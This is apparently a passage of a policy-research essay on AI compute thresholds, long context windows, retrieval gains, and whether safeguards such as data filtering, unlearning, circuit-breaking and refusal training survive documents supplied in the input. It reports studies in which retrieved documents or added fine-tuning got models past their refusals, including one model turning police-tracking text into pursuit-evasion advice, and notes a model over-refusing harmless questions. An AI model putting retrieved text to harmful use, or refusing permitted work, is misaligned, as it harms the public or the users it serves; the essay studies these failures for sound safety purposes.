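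The cache for a million tokens needs about 330 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, the chip on which Meta trained Llama 3, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the cache alone would need five chips. The weights need another 140 gigabytes. If the 64 sets of queries did not share keys and values, the cache would need 2.6 terabytes. Users with different documents need separate caches, so long prompts are expensive to serve even with spare computing power.

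Newer designs reduce both the memory and the computation. In sliding-window attention, a layer compares each token only with its recent neighbours. MiMo-V2-Flash uses this in 39 of its 48 layers, while the remaining layers compare tokens across the whole input and so connect distant passages. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which covers a later model in the series, reports a window of 128 tokens.

Sparse attention selects which distant tokens a layer uses. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models with windows of a million tokens. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, lengthening the inputs from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and then a million, and introduced sparse attention at 64,000.

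Most of V4-Pro's layers alternate between two designs. The first merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, so a million tokens leave 250,000 entries. A quick scoring step then selects the 1,024 highest-scoring entries for full attention. The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all of the roughly 7,800 entries that result. Both also attend to the latest 128 tokens without merging them. Like retrieval with a reranker, the selection step can miss something important.

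At a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as DeepSeek-V3.2, which already used sparse attention, and its cache is 10% as large. Its cache is also about 2% as large as that of a common design with eight sets of keys and values, which Llama 3 uses. At that ratio, the 330-gigabyte cache in the example would shrink to about 7 gigabytes, which fits easily on one chip.

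Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary, which the layer updates at every token. Reading the millionth token then takes no more computation than reading the tenth. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, uses linear attention in most of its layers. Kimi K3 also has no position encoding, so there are no rotations to rescale. A fixed-size summary cannot keep every detail of an ever longer text, which is one reason designers usually mix in some layers of full attention.

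Caching also saves computation between questions. DeepSeek keeps the compressed caches on disk, so a new request that begins with a document the system has already processed can reuse most of the earlier computation. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a second question of 100 tokens about the same million-token document would take about 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP, a five-thousandth of the compute used for the first reading. The figure of seven million prompts therefore applies only to prompts with new text.

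### Windows in late 2026

Context windows of about a million tokens, enough for ten books of 100,000 tokens each, are no longer unusual among open-weight models. Both DeepSeek-V4 models support this length, Solar Open 2 reaches it, and Kimi K3 is advertised as supporting it. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives a design length of up to a million tokens for the Nemotron 3 family. Shorter windows remain common. MiMo-V2-Flash has a window of 256,000 tokens, as does A.X K2 with YaRN.

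Google's Gemini already had a two-million-token window when Hooker wrote in 2024, so the maximum has grown less since then than the number of models with long windows. Gemini's users send their documents to Google, whereas a person who downloads DeepSeek-V4's weights can process documents on private hardware. Bansal and colleagues note that models often accept more text than they can use reliably.

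### Who pays for a long window

Hooker's premise that a longer window often takes minimal FLOP is right for position interpolation and YaRN, and almost right for the larger training stages. Lengthening the window usually adds between a fraction of one percent and several percent to training compute. Even the extensions that use the most compute would take a model over a compute threshold only if it was already close and the law counted the extension. Meta's 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP is still a large amount of computation, and is minimal only relative to the rest of that model's training.

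Most of the expense can fall on whoever runs the model. A service that processed 19,000 new million-token prompts a day with the example model would use about 10^25 FLOP in a year. That is a large expense for a company, but a person with one sensitive document needs only one prompt, which costs about a dollar in computation. Running costs therefore limit how many people can use very long inputs all day, but do very little to prevent a single use by one person.

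## How much supplied information improves performance

Hooker's second premise is that retrieval and long context windows can greatly improve a model's performance. Researchers have plenty of test scores on this, but the scores are hard to compare because they measure different kinds of improvement, such as ten more correct answers in a hundred on a medical examination or a lower prediction error on web pages. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert such results into a common unit, training compute, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*.

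### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement the technique brings. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
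4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Davidson and colleagues used published results, not new experiments, to find cases where a small model that used a technique beat a larger model that didn't. For example, in its RETRO project, DeepMind added retrieval to models it had already trained. One with 172 million parameters then predicted web text better than a 1.5-billion-parameter model without retrieval. Both had trained on the same number of tokens, so training compute was proportional to size, and adding retrieval was equivalent to using about 8 times as much training compute. Adding it took less than 3.3% of the original training compute.

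Besides RETRO, the survey covers three other techniques that supply information through the input. Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a search engine, a question-answering system, a calculator, a translator and a calendar. WebGPT is a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to browse the web. The third technique is simply to put a few solved examples in the prompt.

| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain |
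|---|---|---|
| RETRO's retrieval | Web text (C4) | 8 and 17, for two model sizes |
| RETRO's retrieval | Wikipedia articles (Wikitext103) | 43 |
| RETRO's retrieval | News summaries; last words of passages | almost none |
| Toolformer | Factual knowledge | more than 20 |
| Toolformer | Question answering | more than 7 |
| Toolformer | Translation | none |
| WebGPT, choosing the best of several answers | Truthful answers to misleading questions | more than 220 |
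| Solved examples | SuperGLUE, a set of language tests | more than 26 |
| Solved examples | Everyday physics; questions in conversation | about 2 |

The figure of 220 includes the effect of choosing among several answers, so not all of the gain comes from browsing. The paper also reports a gain of 13 for WebGPT, but that figure compares versions trained on more and fewer demonstrations of browsing, so it measures the value of practice with a browser and doesn't isolate the value of the web pages.

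Epoch AI's summary of the same title covers all kinds of technique and equates the gains from some of them to "5 to 20x more compute". Hooker's essay cites the paper for gains of 5 to 20 times the model's base performance, which is a much stronger claim. An example from Davidson and colleagues shows the difference. A better method of checking mathematical solutions raised a model's score by about 8 percentage points, from 52%. A model with 200 times as much training compute scored 72%, 20 points above the original score. If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the compute-equivalent gain from the better method is 200^(8/20), or about 8, although the score itself rose by less than a sixth.

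Davidson and colleagues warn against relying on any single figure. Papers tend to report the tests on which a new technique does well. Some of the larger models were trained on too little data for their size, which made them easier to beat. A high figure can also mean that extra training does little for a particular test. The gain may change with model size, and the models they studied date from 2023 or earlier. For SaferAI, researchers signing as Eli and Joel tried to extend the estimates over time. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that new experiments should directly test dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* shows that such experiments are possible by measuring the gains from several training algorithms on a small version of GPT-2. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* applies the measure to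 reasoning models, with a gain of about 10 on some tests.

The measure is undefined for some supplied information. For example, no amount of extra training on old data could match the effect of reading a notice about a newly announced software flaw, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about tasks that no model could do without tools, such as those that require browsing the web.

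### Small models with large collections

The largest RETRO model that Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) tested in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* had 7.5 billion parameters and searched a collection of 1.75 trillion tokens. On most parts of the Pile, a varied collection of test texts, it predicted the next token better than two models without retrieval that had 178 billion and 280 billion parameters. The researchers compare the typical benefit of retrieval to that of making a model about ten times larger. The benefit didn't shrink as their models grew from 150 million to 7 billion parameters.

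Some of this improvement came from copying. On Wikitext103, the test with the gain of 43, retrieval from Wikipedia alone reduced perplexity from 23.0 to 19.0. Retrieval from the whole collection reduced it to 3.9, partly because the researchers' filter had missed text that overlapped with the test articles. But retrieval also helped with Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited months after the researchers assembled the collection, so copying doesn't explain all of the improvement. Copying is a flaw in a test of general language ability, but it may be enough for a person who wants a model to use a particular document.

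The results on question answering are easier to interpret. On Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into a search engine, DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter model without retrieval answered 30.4% correctly after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned version with retrieval answered 45.5%.

In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) used the plain retrieval design, with unmodified models. They built a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, varied how much of it the software could search, and gave the model the three best passages for each question. Encoding the whole collection with their small retriever takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or one twenty-thousandth of the European threshold.

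Accuracy on factual questions rose steadily as the searchable collection grew. With fewer than 100 billion tokens to search, Llama-2 7B outperformed two models without retrieval, Llama-2 13B and the newer Llama-3 8B, on both Natural Questions and a trivia test. Meta trained the Llama-2 models on 2 trillion tokens and Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B took about nine times as much training compute as Llama-2 7B. Retrieval therefore improved performance on these questions by at least as much as a ninefold increase in training compute, which is within the range that Davidson and colleagues found.

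These models are old, and newer ones hold many more facts in their weights. But the 2026 BrowseComp results of Pang and colleagues suggest that searching still helps a lot. Their trained search agent scored 61.6%, while GPT-5.5 without search scored at most 28%. The comparison is rough because the models differ, and much of the agent's score came from learning to search well.

### Learning from one book

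Long context windows let users supply a whole body of knowledge instead of a few passages. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues designed a test of this called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model translates between English and Kalamang using a grammar book and some sentence pairs. Kalamang has almost no presence on the internet, so a model that does well must have learned most of what it knows about the language from its input.

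In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated a grammar book's example sentences and word pairs from its explanations of grammar. They gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations from 0 to 100 by how closely the words and letter sequences matched a reference translation.

| Text added to the input | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
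|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's examples and word pairs | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Its example sentences with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |

The book roughly tripled the scores, but nearly all the benefit came from less than a quarter of its text. The explanations alone improved on having no book, perhaps because they still mention Kalamang words, but they added almost nothing once the model had the glossed examples. Gemini seems to have used the book mainly as a phrasebook. Aycock and colleagues also trained a small translation model on the example sentences, and it scored within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book when translating into Kalamang.

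Later work also uses the test, often with material suited to this kind of use. *SIEVE* (2026) uses a version of about 50,000 tokens, which according to *Cartridges* (2025) consists of an overview chapter, a table of the language's smallest meaningful units and the complete word list.

A user can also fill a long window with hundreds of solved examples of a task, such as customer messages with the correct category beside each one. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) found that performance kept improving beyond 2,000 examples and sometimes exceeded that of models fine-tuned on thousands of examples from the same dataset. In one experiment, performance hardly changed when the researchers restricted attention so that each example could use only nearby text, while the final question could still use everything. The model apparently didn't need to compare distant examples with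 one another, which suggests that it was finding examples similar to the question more than working out a general rule from all of them.

In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) tested 12 models on two kinds of task. On tasks where a few similar examples are enough, the best models did well with up to 64,000 tokens of examples. On tasks that require understanding all the examples together, many models' performance dropped sharply at only 16,000 tokens.

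### Why accuracy falls as the input grows

In December 2025, Bansal and colleagues found that the accuracy of Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters fell sharply as the text they were given grew, although it always contained the information they needed. In one task, the models had to find and correct a one-line mistake inserted into a large program. The researchers kept the mistake the same and showed the models between 5 and 10,000 lines of the surrounding code. In the other task, the models had to find one faulty entry in a bank's log of 25 to 500 transactions.

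Extra reasoning helped with short inputs, but the benefit almost disappeared with long ones. The researchers explain this through the attention weights, which add up to one. If m other tokens have scores within Δ of the relevant token's score, then:

- weight of the relevant token ≤ 1 / (1 + m × e^(−Δ))

If ten competing tokens each score at most 2 below the relevant token (Δ = 2), the relevant token gets at most 42% of the attention weight. With a thousand such competitors, it gets at most 0.7%. To guarantee it 90% whatever the other scores are, its score must exceed every other by about 9.1 in a text of 1,000 tokens and by 16.0 in a text of a million. The model generates reasoning tokens with the same parameters and attention mechanism, so each one usually gives the relevant token just as little weight, and they help only if one of them first picks out the fact it contains.

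Bansal and colleagues address this by briefly training the model on the document itself, changing only the weights that produce the attention queries. This worked better than using the same amount of computation for extra reasoning. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average scores by 12.6 and 14.1 points on two sets of long-document tests.

Finding the relevant passage is also harder when its wording differs from the question's. A question about "version 4.2" shares an exact string with the notice that answers it, and many long-context tests allow the same kind of match. NoLiMa, a test that Ali Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025, removes the shared words. In one item, the text says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden. To recognise the relevant sentence, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.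 OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short texts and 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score.

Larger and newer models may do considerably better than these. One Nvidia model from 2026 scored high on RULER even at a million tokens, but a high score on a test that includes finding planted facts doesn't guarantee that a model can combine details scattered through several books.

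### Retrieved passages or the whole document

The Kalamang test also allows a direct comparison of the two techniques. Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini the whole book, all 1,239 sentence pairs, or only a few pairs picked to match the sentence it had to translate, about 800 words in all. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 34.4 with the whole book, 26.6 with all the pairs, and 38.9 with the selected pairs. The three scores for translation from Kalamang were within about a point of one another. Where the useful text is easy to identify, selecting it can be better than supplying everything, and it takes far less computation.

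Questions about long documents can give the opposite result. In 2024, Zhuowan Li and colleagues tested several sets of such questions and found that strong models did better on average with the full text than with retrieved passages. A search can miss a relevant passage, and some questions depend on an entire story or report. But the two methods gave identical answers to more than 60% of the questions, so the researchers gave the model the retrieved passages first and the full text only if it rated the passages insufficient. This kept most of the accuracy with much less computation.

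Practical systems have other reasons to combine retrieval with long context windows. A collection of a trillion tokens is far too large for any current window, so retrieval has to select passages from it. With a longer window, the selection doesn't have to be as precise, because the software can pass on fifty passages instead of three and is less likely to leave out the right one. Models differ in how many passages they can use. In the RETRO experiments, the smallest model benefited from up to 10 retrieved passages and the largest from up to 40, and adding more made predictions worse.

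### Where missing information is not the obstacle

Retrieval did not improve the performance of DeepMind's model on the mathematical part of the Pile. Borgeaud and colleagues suspect that the retrieved passages were unhelpful, either because the collection lacked good ones or because the search missed them. A worked solution to a similar equation also doesn't contain the answer to the one at hand. The researchers saw almost no improvement on summaries of news articles either. They expected none, because everything in the summary was already in the article the model was given.

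Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern on harder examinations. Retrieval improved every model on MMLU, a broad set of academic questions that often require reasoning, but no small model with retrieval overtook a larger one without it. On MedQA, which uses questions from professional medical examinations, only the weakest model clearly benefited. The researchers offer two explanations: these questions depend more on reasoning than on recall, and the collection contained little medical text (6.5 billion tokens of biomedical articles). If the second explanation is right, a better medical collection might help more.

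A model must also be able to use what it reads. Without any supplied text, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B scored almost the same when translating from Kalamang into English, 12.7 and 12.5. With the same glossed examples, Gemini rose to 32.8 and Llama to 24.7. The same text can therefore help one model much more than another, which limits how far supplied information can make up for a weak model.

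Hooker's second premise is well supported for tasks in which the main obstacle is a missing fact, such as naming the affected version of a program or translating a word that appears in no training data. It is much weaker for tasks that need long reasoning over the facts. None of these experiments involved physical work. Even a model that reads a written procedure perfectly can pass on only what can be put into words, such as the right temperature for a reaction, and not the manual skill that comes with practice.

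## Whether safeguards built into a model survive supplied information

Supplied information helps a model most when the main obstacle is a missing fact, and some safeguards deliberately keep facts from the model. A developer can remove documents on a dangerous subject before training, or try to erase what a finished model has learned about it. A developer can also leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Hooker assumes that these safeguards fail, or at least weaken, when someone puts the relevant facts into the input.

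### Stored knowledge and the ability to use a text

Gemini 1.5 Flash had almost no knowledge of Kalamang in its weights, but it could use the Kalamang grammar book because its weights did contain a general skill at matching words and imitating examples. A closed-book test gives the model only the question and measures what its weights contain about a subject. An open-book test adds a passage containing the answer and measures whether the model can find and use it. A model can fail the closed-book version of a test and easily pass the open-book version.

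Supplied information is a problem for machine unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Researchers developed unlearning for privacy, so that people could withdraw their data, and later proposed it for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. Exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining the model without the data, while methods that need less computation only approximate that result. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that even exact unlearning cannot keep a capable model from using the removed knowledge, because a user can supply it again in the input.

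They illustrate this with animals. Suppose a model's idea of a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and its idea of a zebra is an animal that is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes everything about tigers. "Big" and "striped" have to stay, because the model needs them for zebras. A user who writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat has then given the model all it needs to reason about tigers again. If M is the original model, M′ the model after unlearning and x a question about the removed subject, the claim is:

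- M(x) ≈ M′(prompt + x)

Dangerous subjects overlap with useful ones, so a model that can help with school chemistry keeps much of what it would need to follow a dangerous recipe. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who relies on unlearning must also filter the model's inputs and outputs for as long as it is in use. They expect these filters to be imperfect too, because sentences that are harmless alone can be dangerous together.

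The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. The argument depends on the model learning well from its input, which weaker models may not do, and on the user having a good enough description of the missing concept. A user who can already describe the concept completely gains only what the model works out from that description.

### Removing a subject before training

Unlearning can at best match a model that never saw the dangerous documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models and tested them both closed-book and open-book. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included extra scientific papers and examples of following instructions. Each run took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/320 of the European threshold.

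To build the filter, the researchers used a larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract specialised terms from 15,231 papers related to biological threats, and kept 6,178 of the terms. Software then searched every training document for these terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went directly into the training set.

The researchers used two filters on the remaining documents. The strong filter discarded all of them, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier screened the flagged documents and discarded only about half. In a separate check, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant papers, but around half of what it flagged was harmless. Even the most elaborate filter added less than 1% to the training compute.

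The closed-book test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote it to cover knowledge that is close to dangerous biology but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Many of the answers can be guessed from the options, and always choosing the longest option scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version that leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer.

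| Training data | Multiple choice | Options left out | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Without answer options, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored 9 or 10 points above guessing, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model, so filtering removed only about half of the advantage. Remaining clues in the options may explain some of what was left. The unfiltered model also had fairly little knowledge for filtering to remove. Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger but had far more training, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions.

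Filtering worked much better against tampering. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the filtered-out subject, and the models still showed substantial resistance. The researchers concede that this is not a large amount of training in absolute terms. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make.

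The researchers also added false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping this would make a model harder to retrain than one trained only on filtered data. This was not convincingly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject. The false information may have taught the models enough of the vocabulary to guess better.

### The same models with the answer in the input

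For the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer without the abstract, but that a nonexpert would find hard without it and trivial with it.

When given the abstracts, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand text about them. In the tampering tests, hundreds of millions of tokens of further training had not fully restored the missing knowledge, but here a single abstract in the input was enough for a model to answer a question about it. Shumailov and colleagues had predicted this. The result also supports part of Hooker's argument, because models trained with a small fraction of the threshold compute could use technical biology that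 was missing from their weights.

The researchers also tested circuit-breaking, a safeguard that developers apply after training. Each layer of a model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Circuit-breaking trains small additions to several layers. These are meant to leave the activations for ordinary text unchanged and to turn those for text on the forbidden subject at right angles to their original direction, so that later layers can no longer use the information in them.

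Models with circuit-breaking resisted answering the open-book questions even when the input contained the answer. The disruption affects a supplied abstract regardless of its source, because the abstract passes through the same layers as the question. Filtering can't do this, because it only determines which facts the weights hold. The disruption presumably also makes the model less useful to a vaccine researcher who supplies the same abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model's ability to use supplied information could be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give only trusted users access to sensitive collections.

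Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text soon made circuit-breaking ineffective but did not weaken filtering. A company adapting a circuit-broken model to its own work might therefore accidentally undo the safeguard. Models with both defences did better against several kinds of attack than models with either alone. All of the defences failed, alone or together, when the researchers combined further training with supplied information.

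A high score on the open-book test shows only that a model can pick out an answer from a single passage, because the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract. Harder tasks might require the model to combine ten papers, notice that one of them is wrong, or supply a step that all of them leave out. Those tasks depend on background knowledge, some of which the filter may have removed along with the dangerous facts. A filtered model could therefore pass this test and still be a poor reader of specialist literature.

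The size of the models adds to the uncertainty. A much larger model might reconstruct some of the missing facts from the general biology left in its training data, which would make filtering less effective. It would probably also make better use of difficult papers. Multiple-choice questions about harmless related facts are also only a rough measure of whether a model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work.

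O'Brien and colleagues also argue that if a person can find the information on their own with a search tool, a model that uses the same tool probably adds little uplift. This is convincing when the document states the answer plainly, but less so when the person can find the document and can't understand it without the model's explanation.

### Refusals when the model has documents to read

Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, rather than relying on the models not to know the answers. The training examples typically show a user asking a harmful question directly and the model declining. A retrieval system instead sends the model several passages and an instruction to answer from them, and the refusals may not carry over to that kind of input.

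An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without retrieval. They used BM25 to retrieve the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia and told the model to answer only from those. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, classified each response as safe or unsafe. With retrieval, the share of unsafe responses from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe.

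Only 5.3% of the searches returned any paragraph with a harmful answer, so dangerous material in the search results is probably not the main explanation. The table separates those searches from the rest and gives the percentage of unsafe responses for seven of the models.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
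| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Harmful documents had a large effect on every model, and harmless ones had a smaller effect on most of them. Because harmless documents were much more common, they accompanied about four-fifths of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses. Gemma's low figures are misleading because it was bad at using documents, and it refused 22% of harmless questions even though the answers were in the paragraphs it was given.

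An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe responses and found that models sometimes put harmless information to harmful use. In one case, a model turned a paragraph about how police track vehicles into advice on avoiding pursuit. Models also added dangerous details from their own weights, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that models fail to refuse because summarising sources is too unlike the situations in their refusal training.

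The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the documents from that of the instruction that came with them, since the questions without documents had a different instruction. Some harmful documents may also have been classified as harmless, because the researchers counted a document as harmful only if two models agreed that it was.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), by Cheng Yu and colleagues, reports a similar loss of safety in agents that search for information. A single retrieved document was enough to cause it. The loss remained after the researchers improved their agent's search, raising the share of needed documents found in the first five results from 16.8% to 49.7%. On 250 harmless prompts, access to retrieval made no significant difference to a small Llama model, so the problem seems to arise mainly when the request is already harmful or biased.

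*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a partial replication, gives more weight to what the documents contain. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 987 harmful questions with answers in Wikipedia. They put 346 of these, chosen to balance the subjects, to five open-weight models under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and documents on unrelated subjects such as gardens. The researchers chose the documents themselves, so a bad search couldn't make a model look safe. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, with a set of harmless questions for comparison.

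| Model | Harmless questions, answer supplied | Harmful, no documents | Harmful, answer supplied | Harmful, same topic only | Harmful, unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.8% | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 84.4% | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 91.9% | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
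| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All five models could read well enough to answer more than 80% of the harmless questions, so the differences in how many harmful questions they answered come largely from how often each model refused. Llama and Phi answered about 41% of the harmful questions when given the answer, less than half their rate on harmless ones. Qwen answered both kinds equally often, as if its training to refuse had no effect once the answer was in its input.

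The researchers measured safety separately, by having three classifiers vote on whether each response was unsafe. By that measure, too, every model did worst when the documents contained the answer. Documents on the same topic without the answer raised the share of unsafe responses clearly for Qwen and slightly for Phi. The other three models were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer. This conflicts with An and colleagues' finding that harmless documents make most models less safe, although the two experiments used different models and questions. In both experiments, a document containing the answer made a harmful response much more likely.

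Results were safest when the supplied documents were unrelated to the question, but often only because the documents didn't contain an answer. Phi, for example, refused one harmful question because it was dangerous when it had no documents, but because the documents didn't mention the subject when it was given some about gardening. Such a refusal offers no protection once someone supplies a document that covers the subject.

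Indira Saravanan and Fraser also review research that found very long inputs can weaken refusals. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in agents that retrieve records of their own earlier tasks. Even harmless records can make an agent less safe, apparently because they are examples of completing tasks, and the agent follows them in situations that call for caution.

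The evidence is most limited on biology. Only five of the 346 questions concerned biological weapons, while 20 concerned cyberattacks, one of the categories in which unsafe responses tended to rise most when the answer was available. The three classifiers agreed only moderately. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models, because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of use, and the two that An and colleagues tested date from 2024. A model can use documents well and still refuse nearly all harmful questions, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Neither experiment included the separate filters that commercial services usually put around the model.

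### Marking dangerous knowledge instead of removing it

Removing knowledge from a model may make its refusals worse. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour, possibly because a model has to represent such behaviour to avoid it. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) goes further, arguing that a model refuses more precisely if it knows the dangerous answers.

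Token inoculation starts with an existing model and continues its training on biology papers. Software puts a special marker before each sentence that scores above a threshold for danger. In a second stage, the model trains on the same dangerous questions with and without the marker, and learns to give the dangerous answer only when the marker is present and to refuse otherwise. The company that runs the model never inserts the marker when serving the public, so users should get the refusal. Typing the marker into a question made refusals slightly more common.

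On Qwen2.5-14B, token inoculation lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The model's average on general-knowledge and biology questions fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training lowered the WMDP-Bio score further, to 1.9%, but also reduced the general-knowledge and biology average to 47.9%. The difference was clearest on 166 virology questions from a general test, where the model with ordinary refusal training declined 97 and the model with token inoculation declined 33. Token inoculation worked less well on other models, and Llama 3.1-8B still answered 30.2% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly.

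Lee and colleagues also tested whether the refusals were more selective because the model knew the dangerous answers. They varied the share of correct answers in the second stage of training from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more dangerous knowledge tended to be better at separating dangerous questions from harmless ones, though the rank correlation over 24 runs was only moderate (0.54).

Token inoculation suits companies that keep their weights private, and Lee and colleagues claim no more for it than that. The weights still contain the dangerous facts, so anyone who obtained the weights would have more to recover than from a filtered model. But the refusal doesn't depend on the model lacking the answer, so supplying a document that contains the answer doesn't automatically defeat it. However, these scores come from questions without accompanying documents, and ordinary refusals that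 held up well without documents often failed in the retrieval experiments.

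## Biological risk: published knowledge, private data and sequence models

Even when a document gets past a model's safeguards, the model adds to biological risk only if the user couldn't have done as well with the document alone. The third premise of the argument against compute thresholds, that supplied information matters for biological threats, is therefore stronger for some kinds of information than for others. Anyone with a search engine can find published papers and manuals. Very few people can get unpublished or restricted data, and those who have it don't need a model to read it. Biological sequences, the strings of letters that represent proteins and DNA, are mostly public, but people can learn little from reading them, so scientists use specialised models to interpret them.

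### Published text and the objection that search is enough

The main objection is that a person can use the search tool without the model. O'Brien and colleagues raised it against their own open-book result.

To use published knowledge, a person has to find the right text and then apply it correctly. Let f be the chance of finding the text and u the chance of applying it once found, and let f′ and u′ be the same chances with a model's help. Then:

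- uplift = f′ × u′ − f × u

Contrary to the objection, a model can provide uplift even when it searches the same web and finds the same text, because it can raise both the chance that a person finds the text (f) and the chance that they can apply it (u). It can turn a beginner's vague question into the right technical terms, pick the one useful paper out of fifty, combine details from several papers and explain a passage that the beginner wouldn't understand. For example, a person with a 50% chance of finding a text and a 20% chance of applying it would have a 10% chance of doing both. If a model raised these chances to 80% and 30%, the overall chance would be 24%, an uplift of 14 percentage points. A model can also lower u by adding a confident mistake that a beginner doesn't recognise.

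Recent information probably matters less for biological risk than for cyber risk, because basic laboratory methods change slowly, and textbooks, instructional videos and the weights of large models already cover many of them. So the main question for published biology is whether a model helps people use information that has been available for years.

A fair test of that has to give the control group the internet.

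### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus, using only harmless materials. They had goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

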